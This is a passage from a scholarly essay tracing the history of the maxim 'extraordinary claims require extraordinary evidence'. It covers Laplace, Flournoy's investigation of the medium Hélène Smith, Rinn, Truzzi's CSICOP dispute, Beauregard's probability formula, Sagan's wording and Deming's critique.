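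Laplace uses the example to show how much confidence we place in the laws of vision, which we would not think of denying to explain away the dice. He infers that it would take an "immense weight of testimonies" to establish a suspension of natural laws. Testimony could in principle meet this very high standard. His claim that "nothing" could be enough would be literally true only of an event with a probability of zero. He may have meant only that no testimony people actually give could be enough, since he turns immediately to a particular case, the cure of Pascal's niece at Port-Royal in 1656. She had suffered from an infected tear duct for three and a half years and recovered after touching her eye with a supposed thorn from the crown of Jesus. Doctors testified that nature and medicine had played no part, and Racine and Pascal both believed the cure was a miracle. Laplace blames their belief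 on the general opinion of their century, in which miracles did not yet seem improbable.

In another part of the *Essay*, Laplace discusses animal magnetism, an unknown force that some healers claimed to use on their patients. He writes that we are so far from knowing all the agents of nature that it would be unphilosophical to deny phenomena merely because we cannot yet explain them. This applies to Jefferson, who let his doubts about how stones could form in the air count against reports that they had fallen. It is also compatible with Laplace's first statement, because a fact may be unexplained without being very improbable, and even a very improbable fact calls for an examination of the evidence before anyone denies it.

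The best-known sentence credited to Laplace is the rule that the weight of evidence for an extraordinary claim "must be proportioned to its strangeness". QuoteProject's *The weight of evidence for an extraordinary claim* is one of many pages that attribute it to him. Big Think attributes it to the Swiss psychologist Théodore Flournoy, who wrote in 1899 and drew on Laplace's passage about unexplained phenomena.

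## Flournoy's two principles and the testing of mediums

In *From India to the Planet Mars*, Flournoy (1900) called his rule that the weight of evidence should be proportioned to the strangeness of the facts the "Principle of Laplace", which is probably why so many pages wrongly credit it to Laplace.

Hume and Laplace had mostly weighed reports of past events. Flournoy applied his rule to a medium, a woman through whom the dead supposedly communicated with the living, and attended her séances for about five years. Spiritualists, who believed in such communication, said it happened regularly in private houses, so a doubter could go and watch, and ask for better test conditions the next time.

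### Who had to prove what

Skepticblog reprints many statements of the maxim by nineteenth- and early twentieth-century writers with opposing views. In 1824 W. C. Brownlee used it against the Quakers, some of whose women claimed to prophesy. "Extraordinary claims can rest only on extraordinary proofs", he wrote. Since these women claimed the office of the biblical prophets, he wanted them to work miracles or predict events, and he said they could do neither. He thought every true prophet of the past had readily supplied such proof.

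In an 1856 book, William Gordon, a clergyman who thought Spiritualism satanic, demanded that mediums provide proof that corresponded to their claims, obtained under circumstances that would satisfy reasonable minds. In 1878 he used the same rule to defend Christianity. He argued that if God reveals truths to people, miracles should accompany the revelation, because they are extraordinary proof of an extraordinary claim.

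E. V. Zollars wrote in 1895 that Jesus had to prove his divinity, and had done so through his miracles, his teachings and the prophecies he fulfilled. Zollars offers miracles as proof, although for Hume they need proof themselves. Zollars's readers had only reports of the miracles, so a sceptic could agree that Jesus had to prove his divinity and still ask Zollars for extraordinary evidence that each miracle took place.

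James Coates, who believed in spirit photography, claimed in 1911 that written messages appeared on photographic plates that nobody had exposed. He accepted that "extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence" and said he was giving as much of it as his space allowed. But a long list of such plates would not be enough if someone could have tampered with every one of them.

All four writers accepted the maxim, but it did not settle their disagreements about who had satisfied it. In 1877, a critic of the preacher Edward Irving's followers identified part of the reason. One of the followers' writers knew that he needed extraordinary proofs and sincerely offered some, but the critic suspected that strong feeling had made him a bad judge of evidence.

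### All is possible, but not equally possible

Flournoy held the chair of experimental psychology at the University of Geneva. In December 1894 a colleague invited him to the séances of a woman of about thirty, who worked for a business and took no money for them. He calls her Hélène Smith. Psi Encyclopedia's *Théodore Flournoy* gives her real name as Catherine Élise Müller. In trance she relived earlier lives as an Indian princess and as Marie Antoinette, and she visited Mars and spoke its language. A spirit named Leopold, supposedly the eighteenth-century adventurer Cagliostro, spelled out messages by moving a table or her finger. Flournoy thought she was honest and that Leopold was part of her own mind.

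In a chapter on "supernormal appearances", Flournoy asks whether any of the medium's feats require principles that science had not yet accepted. He sets himself two rules. The "Principle of Hamlet", taken from Hamlet's words about ghosts, is that all is possible. The "Principle of Laplace" is that "the weight of the evidence should be proportioned to the strangeness of the facts".

Both rules come from Laplace's passage on animal magnetism. Laplace first warns against denying what we cannot explain, then adds that we should examine such phenomena more carefully the harder they are to accept. Coste, in *Les phénomènes psychiques occultes* (1895), had printed only the first half as an epigraph, leaving out the call for careful examination.

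Flournoy thinks people who forget the Principle of Hamlet mistake the limits of their own system for the limits of nature. His examples are the opponents of Galileo who refused to look through the telescope, the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, and the learned societies that denied meteorites. People who forget the Principle of Laplace believe too easily. If a stone drops to the floor at an occult gathering, it may have passed through the wall by dematerialising, or a joker may have brought it in his pocket. Both are possible, but the first is less likely and needs more evidence.

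In terms of odds, the Principle of Hamlet means that no one should start from a probability of zero. Flournoy says that even the most thoroughly refuted proposition keeps some probability, the point Earman later made against Hume. The Principle of Laplace concerns how much evidence is needed when the starting probability is low, so it is useless to anyone who starts from zero.

Flournoy calls the Principle of Laplace vague and deplorably elastic. He says people would soon agree if they could put numbers on the strangeness of a fact, the weight of the evidence and the required proportion between them. Logic gives some control over the weight of evidence, but how strange a fact seems depends on a person's temperament, religion and philosophy. Suppose one investigator thinks the odds against telepathy are 100 to 1 and another thinks they are a billion to 1. If both apply the rule correctly,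 evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of telepathy should bring the first to odds of 10 to 1 in favour, while the second should still think the odds are a million to 1 against.

He therefore asked investigators to confess their leanings before giving a verdict, and to keep the verdict provisional. Before discussing messages from the dead, he himself admits that spiritism makes him laugh, that his Christian faith gives him all the assurance he wants about a future life, and that he would prefer the supposed demonstrations to be false. Confessing a bias does not remove it, but it lets readers allow for it.

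### Flowers, oranges and an Italian medium

The strangest claims about Smith concerned apports, objects supposedly brought into a closed room from elsewhere. Before Flournoy met her, roses and violets had fallen on the séance table in midwinter, and her spirits had brought Chinese coins and seashells still covered with sand. Spiritists displayed some of these objects in public, and Flournoy remarks that anyone could confirm they were real. But a coin's existence does not show how it got into the room. The sittings had taken place in the dark, and an apport would require either a fourth dimension or the passage of matter through a solid wall. Flournoy was tempted to apply Laplace's harsher remark, that nothing can balance the improbability of some things. He stopped short of calling every such story false, as his first principle required, but he said that even in the best-known cases the evidence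 was too weak for claims so strange.

Flournoy thought telekinesis, the movement of objects without contact, much less strange. It would upset physiology but leave matter and space as they were. He imagined that it might work like the temporary limbs an amoeba puts out. He gave three grounds for believing in it. First, the physicist Marc Thury had written a report that Flournoy considered a model of observation, and conversations with Thury increased his trust in it. Second, he found genuine movements more probable than the alternatives in several published cases. Third, he had attended séances with the Italian medium Eusapia Paladino at the scientist Charles Richet's house. Psi Encyclopedia dates these to 1898 and quotes his later account, in which something like a large hand grasped him while he could clearly see the medium's limbs, which were too far away to reach him.

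After these sittings Flournoy regarded telekinesis as practically certain. He says that to doubt it he would have had to distrust his sight, hearing, touch and ordinary critical sense, or suspect Richet and his colleagues of fraud. Fraud by Richet and his colleagues does seem unlikely, but a good conjurer can deceive people with ordinary senses and judgment without the host's help. Flournoy knew that he might be wrong, and promised to be the first to laugh if someone exposed the trick.

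This belief did not make him accept the stories about Smith. In the best of them, a visitor annoyed her by saying that Leopold had appeared to another woman. Smith felt a pain in her temple, and one of two oranges on the piano rolled off to her feet. It was put back, but after the visitor left it disappeared from the piano, and the family heard something fall. Smith found the orange at the front door, ten yards away. The second orange then followed it, as if thrown after the visitor.

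Flournoy considers that anger might have released a power of moving things at a distance, or that Smith might have thrown the oranges herself unconsciously. The second explanation would mean that her parents and the visitor failed to notice her movements, but he finds that easier to accept than telekinesis. This seems right even for someone who believes in telekinesis, because it would still be rare, whereas people often fail to notice what others are doing.

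Flournoy heard of at most half a dozen such episodes and saw none, though he repeatedly asked Smith and Leopold for a demonstration. His conclusion that he had found "a little telekinesis and telepathy" therefore goes beyond the evidence in his chapter. In the preface, his translator goes further and states that Smith really had the power to move objects at a distance.

### Telepathy and its misses

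Flournoy thought telepathy was hardly strange. Brains are centres of complicated chemical activity, so he found it difficult to believe that they gave off no waves that could affect other brains. He compared telepathic influences to the jump of a flea in Australia, which must move the whole earth a little, and suggested that they might likewise be real but usually too weak to notice. He admitted that no single piece of evidence for telepathy was convincing, and relied instead on the agreement between many independent kinds of evidence. He added that someone might one day trace them all to a common source of error, a possibility that Babbage had excluded by assuming independent witnesses.

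Flournoy did not find telepathy very strange, so he needed only moderately good evidence of it from Smith. He tried several times to appear to her in the evening from his home a kilometre away. Only one attempt was a striking success, and he thought it might have been a coincidence. Smith once dreamed that he came to her door looking emaciated, at about the time he fell ill in the country. But nobody wrote down the date of the dream, and she mentioned it to his colleague only three weeks later, after the colleague had told her of the illness. She also predicted days on which Flournoy would be troubled, and was wrong as often as she was right, though a list of only the successes would have looked impressive.

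Better cases involved a fellow employee of Smith's, whom Flournoy calls Balmès. Riding home in a streetcar, Smith had a vision of Balmès talking to a lady and heard him say "It is very curious, extraordinary", before a violent shock ended the vision. Balmès admitted that he had visited a lady at that hour and used those words, and that a ringing doorbell had interrupted them. Another time Smith looked into a glass ball and saw a pistol above his head, and that day a friend offered him a pistol during a quarrel. But the quarrel came more than two hours after the vision, and she had known that an upsetting telegram had called him away, so she could have guessed that a weapon might be involved. Flournoy thought the streetcar vision the best of her cases but still found it open to objection.

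### The dressmaker and the mayor

In many of her other successes, Smith gave information that she had apparently never learned. Flournoy usually attributed this to cryptomnesia, in which a memory returns but the person does not recognise it as a memory. When Smith lost a brooch, a message through the table directed her to take a lantern and follow a certain path to a block of white stone. She and three friends found the brooch a yard from the stone. Her friends thought this proved that Leopold was a spirit, but Flournoy supposed that some part of her mind had noticed the brooch fall. He knew of no case in which she had found an object that someone else had hidden and that she could not have known about. Such a case would have been much stronger evidence, because a forgotten memory could not explain it.

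At their first meeting, Smith astonished Flournoy with a vision of two dark-haired brides and the name Dandiran. His mother and her sister had married on the same day, and the sister's husband was called Dandiran. Smith's later visions about him were also accurate, but Flournoy found it odd that they all came in the first six séances and contained only facts that many people in Geneva had known. He also noticed that they all concerned his mother's family during two short periods, the first long before Smith was born.

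This looked to Flournoy like a few secondhand memories. Before questioning Smith's mother, he wrote to Professor Dandiran, who remembered that the family had once employed her as a dressmaker. She confirmed it, and the two periods in the visions matched the times when she had been in contact with the family. Spirits or telepathy might also have produced accurate visions, but they would give no reason to expect this match.

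The last case is harder to explain. In February 1899 Smith had a vision of an old man in a village called Chessenaz, and wrote "Chaumontet, syndic" in a strange hand. The old man told her he had been syndic, or village mayor, in 1839. In March she wrote a greeting from a priest named Burnier. Chessenaz is a real village 26 kilometres from Geneva, and Flournoy wrote to its mayor. The mayor replied that a Jean Chaumontet had been syndic in 1838–39 and an André Burnier priest until 1841. He enclosed a payment order that both men had signed, and their signatures closely resembled the ones Smith had written.

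Flournoy suspected that Smith had once seen such a document. She denied it, though she had passed through the area on a short trip about twelve years earlier and her family had a cousin in a nearby town. He found no evidence that she had seen the signatures, and he leaves readers to decide. Like the number 79 in Laplace's urn, the details are too specific to be lucky guesses, but a forgotten document could explain them as well as a spirit could. Flournoy also asks why a man dead for half a century should keep his old handwriting when signing with someone else's hand. Still, cryptomnesia is a convenient explanation because it is hard to show that a person never saw something. It is better supported in the case of the dressmaker, where he found how the information could have reached Smith.

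Smith stopped cooperating with Flournoy after the book appeared, according to Psi Encyclopedia. He had already complained that believers obtained magnificent phenomena but would not let anyone examine them, while critical investigators obtained almost nothing. He was inclined to think that a critical observer's presence might inhibit a medium. It might also prevent mistakes and tricks.

### Rinn and the exclusion of fraud

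Joseph Rinn, an American businessman and friend of the escape artist Harry Houdini, knew conjuring, had long experience of mediums, and reproduced their feats by trickery. He told the *New York Times* in 1906 that wonderful phenomena without "wonderful evidence" were valueless as far as truth was concerned. In a 1911 *Washington Post* article, quoted by Skepticblog, he said that no such evidence existed, because "at no time have mediums produced phenomena under conditions where fraud has been impossible".

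Rinn's version concerns how people obtain the evidence. Extra sitters, like Babbage's extra witnesses, add little if one trick could fool them all. Preventing the trick makes the same observation far less likely if the phenomenon is not real, which raises the likelihood ratio. Flournoy had run a test of this kind in 1893, when a father and daughter who performed telepathy on stage visited his laboratory. The daughter failed whenever he kept her father from making the slightest sound.

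Rinn demanded too much if he meant "impossible" literally, since Flournoy was right that nobody can completely exclude an unsuspected error. It is enough for fraud under the test conditions to be less probable than the phenomenon. Rinn's demand is also too narrow, because honest people can produce false evidence. If Smith's mother had told her about the weddings years before, searching Smith for hidden wires or holding her hands throughout a séance would not have prevented her vision of the two brides.

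## Truzzi, Sagan and the modern slogan

Few people now remember Rinn, but his demand returned in the 1970s, when American interest in the paranormal was strong. A 1973 Gallup poll found that 15 million Americans said they had had a UFO experience, and two physicists published a book on the supposed psychic powers of Uri Geller, who claimed to bend spoons with his mind. Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist at Eastern Michigan University and an amateur magician, studied such claims and the people who argued about them.

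In late 1975, Truzzi wrote in a letter to the journal *Parapsychology Review* that "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof." In his example, which Skepticblog reprints, one witness says he saw two men shaking hands last Saturday, and another says he saw two men floating in the air in defiance of gravity. The first witness may be lying and the second telling the truth, but Truzzi says scientists will accept the first claim with less evidence, because the second would require "a radical reconstruction of our view of nature".

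Hume would also have doubted the second witness more, but for a different reason. He compares how often people lie or make mistakes with how often men float, while Truzzi looks at how much existing knowledge scientists would have to give up. The two reasons usually lead to the same verdict, because the large body of evidence for a theory such as gravity also makes an exception improbable.

### Who said it first

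In 1976, Truzzi repeated the rule in an editorial in the first issue of *The Zetetic*, the journal of the new Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal (CSICOP), and linked it to Hume on miracles. That year, according to O'Toole, Kendrick Frazier wrote that "extraordinary proof is necessary for extraordinary claims" and credited Truzzi. Carl Sagan's version, with "evidence" in place of "proof", appeared in the *Washington Post* on 16 December 1977. Bill Mullins found no earlier example from Sagan.

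Truzzi used the rule again in 1978 in *Zetetic Scholar*, a journal he had founded. Sagan included his sentence in *Broca's Brain* (1979) and said it on television in *Cosmos*. Figs in Wintertime's *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* dates the *Cosmos* segment to 14 December 1980. That winter, the *Skeptical Inquirer* printed the sentence with "demand" instead of "require" and without naming an author.

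According to Skepticblog, Sagan was regularly using the line by 1974, "when it appeared in his book *Broca's Brain*", which would put him a year ahead of Truzzi. But the book came out in 1979, and Skepticblog cites only a 1993 reprint. The book collects essays from several years, which may explain the earlier date. Truzzi's letter is the earliest modern example until someone finds the sentence in a text that Sagan published before 1975.

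Truzzi later said that he had turned the ideas of Hume and Laplace into the popular phrase and that Sagan had made it famous. Figs in Wintertime agrees that Sagan borrowed it. The two men had many chances to hear each other's phrases, since both were active in the same movement and Truzzi studied and taught at Cornell University, where Sagan was a professor. Mullins thinks that one of them coined the sentence and the other picked it up before 1977, but he does not decide who coined it. The 1975 letter makes Truzzi the more likely source, but Mullins wrote before O'Toole published the list that includes it.

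This still does not prove that Sagan took the slogan from Truzzi. Brownlee had used nearly the same words in 1824, and Coates's sentence of 1911 differs from Sagan's only in its verb. Truzzi or Sagan could have met an older version or come up with the sentence independently.

### How Truzzi measured the extraordinary

Truzzi explained the rule most fully in *On the Extraordinary* (1978). He wrote that parapsychologists, who study telepathy and similar powers experimentally, often pointed out that their controls were stricter than those in most experimental psychology. Critics could reply that the controls should be stricter, because the claims seemed stranger to them than most claims in psychology. But parapsychologists also suspected that nothing would satisfy some critics, who would suggest, without direct evidence, that an experimenter had cheated. Truzzi thought it would help if both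 sides were clearer about what "extraordinary" meant.

He begins by separating an event from its explanation, since either can be extraordinary without the other. This gives four combinations, with examples adapted from his:

| | Ordinary explanation | Extraordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary event** | Routine science | A crop fails, and people blame the gods |
| **Extraordinary event** | A "mind-reading" horse scores well because people unconsciously give it cues | Someone reports a little green man, and the explanation is a visit from another galaxy |

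Truzzi says a scientist should first ask whether anything unusual happened. If it did, the scientist should look for an ordinary explanation and consider an extraordinary one only when all the ordinary ones have failed. He rules out extraordinary explanations of ordinary events, because a simpler explanation is available. He also warns that eliminating the ordinary explanations would not establish the one the claimant prefers. If people guessed hidden cards better than chance, and nobody could find a flaw in the experiment, telepathy would still have to compete with other extraordinary explanations, including demonic possession.

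Much of the earlier dispute lacked this distinction. Under Truzzi's scheme, Jefferson should have judged whether a stone had fallen at Weston before asking how it could have got into the clouds.

Truzzi then defines the extraordinary as the unexpected, and asks whose expectations count. Most people would be amazed by a picture of an adult thirty inches tall, but a scientist would not be, because current theory allows for such a person. A scientist would be amazed by a living animal of a supposedly extinct species, though local people might have seen it for years. For scientific purposes, he proposes to measure an event against what the general body of scientific knowledge would lead people to expect. Claims are then extraordinary to different degrees, rather than simply ordinary or extraordinary.

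The measure changes the usual ranking of paranormal claims. Most people find Bigfoot more bizarre than telepathy, but an unknown ape would hardly disturb zoology, while telepathy would force psychologists to rethink a great deal. Precognition, or knowledge of the future, would be stranger still, because it might change physicists' ideas of time. Truzzi concluded that telepathy needs more proof than Bigfoot and less than precognition. He was surprised that a leading critic of the paranormal found parapsychology more believable than the work of Michel Gauquelin, who claimed to have found correlations between the positions of planets and people's lives. Gauquelin proposed no cause for the correlations, so they contradicted no important theory in astronomy or biology. Truzzi thought the work's association with astrology had put the critic off.

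Flournoy had complained that the strangeness of a fact depends on the temperament of the person judging it. Truzzi's measure is an improvement, because people who disagree about whether telepathy exists can still agree about which theories it would contradict. But his method does not measure how improbable a claim is. A large ape in North American forests would contradict no theory, yet people have searched for one for decades without finding a body, which is a good reason to think that none exists.

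Scientific theories can also disagree with each other. Truzzi points out in a later paper, *Zetetic Ruminations on Skepticism and Anomalies in Science*, that nineteenth-century physicists thought the sun was too young for evolution to have had enough time. Darwin's theory was extraordinary by the standards of physics, but biologists kept it, and physicists revised the age of the sun after they discovered nuclear fusion. Truzzi says in the same paper that an event is anomalous only in relation to a particular theory.

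### What he meant by proof

In the later paper, Truzzi explains that "extraordinary" proof means proof that is stronger than usual, in quality or quantity, and that the standards stay the same. He did not use "proof" to mean a demonstration that ends all doubt. Someone who claims telepathy therefore has to do more of what other psychologists do, or do it better, but does not have to meet a special test for the paranormal.

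In the 1978 paper, Truzzi also distinguishes how extraordinary an event is, how credible its narrator is, and how plausible the narrative is. The hardest case to dismiss is a credible narrator's plausible report of an extraordinary event, such as when a reputable scientist uses easily checked procedures and finds an astounding correlation. Truzzi says people should at least tentatively accept such a report until others have tried to repeat the work. He thinks it is more likely to be true than a poor report of an ordinary event.

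This is hard to reconcile with the rule, because a credible witness can clearly report a very improbable event and still almost certainly be wrong, like Laplace's witness to the white ball. Truzzi's own conclusion is more cautious: a single such report may not be enough for a final judgment, and people should remain sceptical, though less so than before. This fits better with his claim that the evidence must be proportional to how extraordinary the event is.

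The philosopher Laurent Beauregard put the rule into mathematical form in the same issue of *Zetetic Scholar*. He reduces it to three probabilities. A is the probability of the paranormal claim before the evidence, L is the probability of getting the same evidence if the claim is false, and P is the probability of the claim after the evidence. He assumes that a true claim would be certain to produce the evidence, which gives

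P = A / (A + (1 − A) × L).

Beauregard's sceptic starts with a low A, while his believer starts with A at one half because he takes existing science to be neutral about the claim. If an experiment has only a one in a hundred chance of producing its result by fraud or error, and the sceptic's A is one in a thousand, the sceptic's P is about 9% and the believer's is about 99%. (The figures are illustrations, not Beauregard's.) If the experiment is worthless, so that L is 1, the believer's P returns to one half. Beauregard remarks that, for such a believer, bad evidence can therefore fail to confirm the claim but can never count against it.

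Beauregard also discusses an argument that he attributes to the philosopher C. D. Broad, who rejected its conclusion. When an honest and careful investigator reports something paranormal, a mistake or fraud would be abnormal but would not violate a law of nature. On this argument, human error is always the more reasonable explanation, however good the evidence. Beauregard objects that this would rule out every fundamental discovery that threatened established science. The argument also doesn't account for how improbable an error can be when several people would have to make it independently, as with Babbage's six witnesses.

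### Inquiry and debunking at CSICOP

According to a press report, *Skeptics Criticized on Paranormal Issue*, CSICOP grew out of a public denunciation of astrology signed by 186 scientists and philosophers. The philosopher Paul Kurtz invited Truzzi to co-chair the Committee with him. Truzzi helped write its bylaws and edited its journal, which became the *Skeptical Inquirer*, but he soon resigned.

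Truzzi and Kurtz disagreed partly about who the journal was for. Psi Encyclopedia's *Marcello Truzzi* says he wanted it to be scholarly and open to both believers and sceptics. Kurtz wanted a magazine for the general public that would evaluate fringe claims and teach people to reason about them. The Los Angeles Times' *What's Beyond Belief?* quotes Kurtz as saying people should treat paranormal claims as they would their used car dealer.

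They also disagreed about what the Committee was for. In a 1989 talk, printed as *Reflections on the Reception of Unconventional Claims in Science*, Truzzi (1990) says that other members attacked him for being too soft on believers in the paranormal. He had wanted to ask the best researchers for their best evidence, but he found the Committee more interested in the most visible targets, such as the *National Enquirer*. He objected mainly that it claimed to speak for science when it was an advocate for one side. He said its members were "simply lawyers" and were not qualified to act as judge and jury.

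In the first editorial of *Zetetic Scholar*, Truzzi calls the Committee's magazine a needed forum for the orthodox position and says that both sides should have lawyers. He wanted his own journal to be a "friend of the court" that would give scientists the full information. He still placed the burden of proof on the claimant, and said that it increased in proportion to how extraordinary the claim was. *Zetetic Scholar* (1978) reports that by the second issue, several parapsychologists had complained that the journal gave too much space to debunking, while several critics had complained that it was too conciliatory.

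Truzzi's account is one side of the quarrel. Frazier (1996), in *History of CSICOP*, describes the Committee as an independent body that evaluates claims scientifically and tries to give the public and scholars reliable information. That aim is a good reason to begin with the *National Enquirer*, which has far more readers than parapsychology journals do. But a committee that mostly examines tabloid stories can tell the public only that those stories are false, and it needs other evidence before it can reject the claims based on the best experiments.

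The two projects also call for different uses of the maxim. An investigator can use it to work out how much more evidence a claim needs, while a campaigner is more likely to use it as a reason for the public to reject the claim now. Both uses may be justified, but only the investigator has to say what evidence would be enough.

### The burden on the person who denies

In 1987, Truzzi argued that scepticism means doubt rather than denial, and he called critics who went beyond doubt "pseudo-skeptics". In his account, a true sceptic says that a claimant has not proved the claim, and goes on using the established theories. This sceptic has nothing to prove because he makes no claim of his own. A critic who says that the claim is false, or that some particular error produced the result, is making a claim, and Truzzi says that he "also has to bear a burden of proof".

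Some of these counter-claims are themselves extraordinary. Truzzi's examples are the claims that a UFO was a giant plasma and that someone in a telepathy experiment heard signals pitched too high for normal ears. By the critic's own rule, these explanations also need strong evidence. Truzzi complained more often that critics showed that a subject could have cheated and then assumed that he had. An opportunity to cheat makes an experiment less convincing, but it does not show that anyone cheated. Truzzi made an exception for a subject known to have cheated before.

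Truzzi criticised believers for the opposite mistake. The criminologist Cesare Lombroso had defended Eusapia Paladino, the medium who convinced Flournoy, by saying that the existence of wigs does not disprove that of real hair. Truzzi thought that people who argued this way clung to anything left unexplained, as though a critic had to refute every piece of evidence ever offered.

In *Comments on Marcello Truzzi's Paper*, Beauregard (1978) had already defended C. E. M. Hansel, a critic of telepathy experiments who alleged fraud without evidence of it. Truzzi had said that the presumption of fraud could not be tested and had no place in science. Beauregard replied that Hansel was following a reasonable principle about the burden of proof.

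Both men seem to be partly right, because a general denial needs less evidence than a particular explanation. Suppose the odds against telepathy are 10,000 to 1, and an experiment's results are 100 times more probable if telepathy is real than if it is not. After the experiment, the odds against telepathy are still 100 to 1, and a critic can be about 99% sure that something else produced the results. He does not need to know what it was, just as de Retz could disbelieve the story of the regrown leg without tracing how it began. But if ten flaws were equally likely to have produced the results, he should be only about 10% sure of any one of them. Hansel could reasonably say there had probably been some mistake or deception, but to accuse a particular experimenter of fraud, he would have needed evidence against that person.

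The example also shows a weakness in Truzzi's idea that the sceptic has nothing to prove. The critic's confidence depends on starting odds of 10,000 to 1 against telepathy, and someone who started at 10 to 1 against would end up favouring it. A person who doubts a claim strongly enough to ignore it has already judged it improbable, and others can ask why. Truzzi comes close to admitting this when he says that scientists may ignore an unproved claim and give it a low probability, and that in practice they treat the highly improbable as though it were impossible. Most scientists could give good reasons for treating telepathy this way, but the other side's burden of proof is not one of them.

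Truzzi also describes how the rule can trap an honest claimant. A researcher who reports only an unexplained correlation needs less evidence than one who announces a new force of nature, but other scientists may think the result too trivial to study. If he stresses how revolutionary it is, he gets their attention, but they demand more proof. Truzzi thought critics should therefore examine the strongest evidence for the most modest version of the claim, whatever the claimant had said.

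### Sagan's sentence in its paragraph

Sagan's best-known printing of the sentence is in "Night Walkers and Mystery Mongers", a chapter of *Broca's Brain*. According to *Skeptic*, the *Skeptical Inquirer* published an excerpt from the chapter in 1986. Sagan leads up to the sentence by describing a debate within a committee. Some members wanted to fight every doctrine that resembled pseudoscience, while others wanted to judge each issue on its merits, with the burden of proof on whoever proposed the idea. Sagan sides with the second group. He says that people should certainly pursue the extraordinary, then adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

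The committee is almost certainly CSICOP, which Sagan supported and which had just divided over this question. A note on Wikipedia identifies it as the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and had no reason to debate how to treat pseudoscience. CSICOP was founded in 1976, so if it is the committee Sagan meant, that is another reason to doubt the 1974 date for the passage.

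In this paragraph Sagan is close to Truzzi, who also wanted to examine each claim on its merits and leave the burden with the claimant. People who quote only the last sentence leave out the part about pursuing the extraordinary. Truzzi later complained that Sagan had popularised the phrase into "what is almost the war cry of some scoffers", meaning people who judged claims without full inquiry. The complaint applies to many people who repeated the sentence, but less to what Sagan wrote in 1979.

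Sagan gave other reasons for demanding strong evidence. In "The Burden of Skepticism", Sagan (1987) says that he finds the idea of alien visitors thrilling, and that their visits would save him much effort in his own search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He thinks people should be most careful about the claims they would most like to be true. This is good advice about bias, but it also applies to ordinary claims. A man who badly wants to believe that his business is making money should check the accounts carefully, even though a profit is not extraordinary.

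In 1994, Sagan told the *New York Times Magazine* that extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence "on issues of this importance". He was criticising John Mack, who studied people who said aliens had abducted them. Sagan complained that Mack relied on anecdotes and on his judgment that people in such distress must be telling the truth. Distress is evidence of sincerity, but sincere witnesses can still be mistaken.

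A claim's importance differs from its improbability. Truzzi noted that a government might reasonably pay for research into telepathy while thinking it very unlikely to exist, because even partial success would matter so much to the military. Importance can therefore be a reason to investigate a claim on weak evidence. It can also be a reason to want strong evidence before announcing that the claim is true, which is presumably what Sagan had in mind.

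### How the rule had changed since Hume

Hume's rule was for reports of things that a witness could see, and Truzzi's floating men still fit it. But Truzzi and Sagan also applied the rule to laboratory statistics and to theories, such as the theory that spaceships cause UFO sightings. Someone can accept that a witness saw a light in the sky and doubt that it was a spaceship, without thinking that the witness lied or hallucinated. Hume's comparison therefore has to include the other things the light might have been.

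The modern sentence also leaves out one side of that comparison, the chance that the evidence is misleading. Truzzi and Sagan mention only the strangeness of the claim when they ask for evidence. Someone who uses only their sentence can say that the evidence is not extraordinary enough without asking how else it could have come about, which Hume's maxim requires.

Because the slogan is a demand, it also involves the burden of proof, which Hume's general maxim does not. Truzzi made the connection explicit by comparing science to a court in which the claimant must make the case. When the evidence falls short, Hume's listener concludes that the report is probably false, whereas Truzzi's court treats the claim as unproved and the claimant may return with more evidence. Hume was a denier by Truzzi's definition, since he declared the cures at the Paris tomb impossible. Truzzi would therefore have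 asked him to prove that they were impossible, and Hume would have answered that uniform experience was his proof.

"Proof" had changed its meaning by then. Truzzi borrowed the word from the law courts, where proof comes in degrees, but many readers take it to mean something final. Sagan's "evidence" doesn't suggest finality, since people don't usually expect a single piece of evidence to settle a question. But "extraordinary evidence" is easier to read as evidence of some remarkable kind, and Sagan did not add Truzzi's explanation that "extraordinary" meant only "stronger than usual".

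## What the slogan asserts and what it leaves open

The five authors most often quoted for the maxim disagreed about what it covers, what it requires, and what a person should conclude when the evidence falls short.

| Author | What the rule is about | What makes a thing extraordinary | What the author asks for | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Reports of past events | Uniform experience counts against it | Testimony whose falsehood would be the greater miracle | The report is probably false |
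| Laplace | Reports of facts | It belongs to a very small class of possible outcomes | "Strong proofs", with no special kind required | A lie or mistake is more probable than the fact |
| Flournoy | The supposed feats of mediums | It seems strange to the person judging, given his science, religion and temperament | Evidence in proportion to the strangeness | The feat remains possible, and any verdict is provisional |
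| Truzzi | Events and explanations put to scientists | Scientific knowledge would not lead people to expect it | More or better proof of the usual kind | The claim is unproved but not disproved |
| Sagan | Claims of any sort, especially pseudoscientific ones | Not defined | "Extraordinary evidence", not defined | Not stated |

Sagan's version, which most people repeat, leaves three of these questions open. In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016), David Deming complains that because Sagan never defined "extraordinary", others have applied the word to any idea that goes against majority opinion.

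Deming's main example comes from geology. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cold period, the Younger Dryas. They pointed to sediment of that age containing tiny glass and carbon spheres, unusually high levels of iridium and signs of widespread fires. Two critics, Pinter and Ishman, called this an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence, and warned that taking "spectacular stories" seriously would use up scientific credibility. Scientists still dispute the hypothesis, and Deming may overrate the evidence for it. But he is right to object to the critics' warning, because a risk to the reputation of science is not evidence against an impact.

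### Five meanings of "extraordinary claim"

A claim may be improbable given the evidence a person already has. Suppose a stranger says he was born on 29 February. Only about one person in 1,461 was, so the listener needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1,460 to think the claim more likely true than false. The maxim applies but is easy to satisfy. A driving licence would do, and the man's word might be enough, since few people would invent that date.

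A claim may contradict an established law, as in Deming's example of lead that stays in the air when released. This is improbable because people have so much evidence that lead falls. Calling this a law adds nothing to that evidence, and a law may fail under conditions nobody has tested. Deming notes that physicists regarded Newton's mechanics as accurate for more than two centuries before finding that it breaks down at speeds near that of light.

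A claim can be unfamiliar without being extraordinary. Deming says the claim that a heavier-than-air machine could fly was never extraordinary. People had seen countless heavy objects fall, but those objects had no engines or wings. Weinberg, in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?*, agrees that novelty does not by itself change how much evidence a claim needs. A sensible person in 1900 could still have doubted a particular inventor, because so many earlier machines had crashed.

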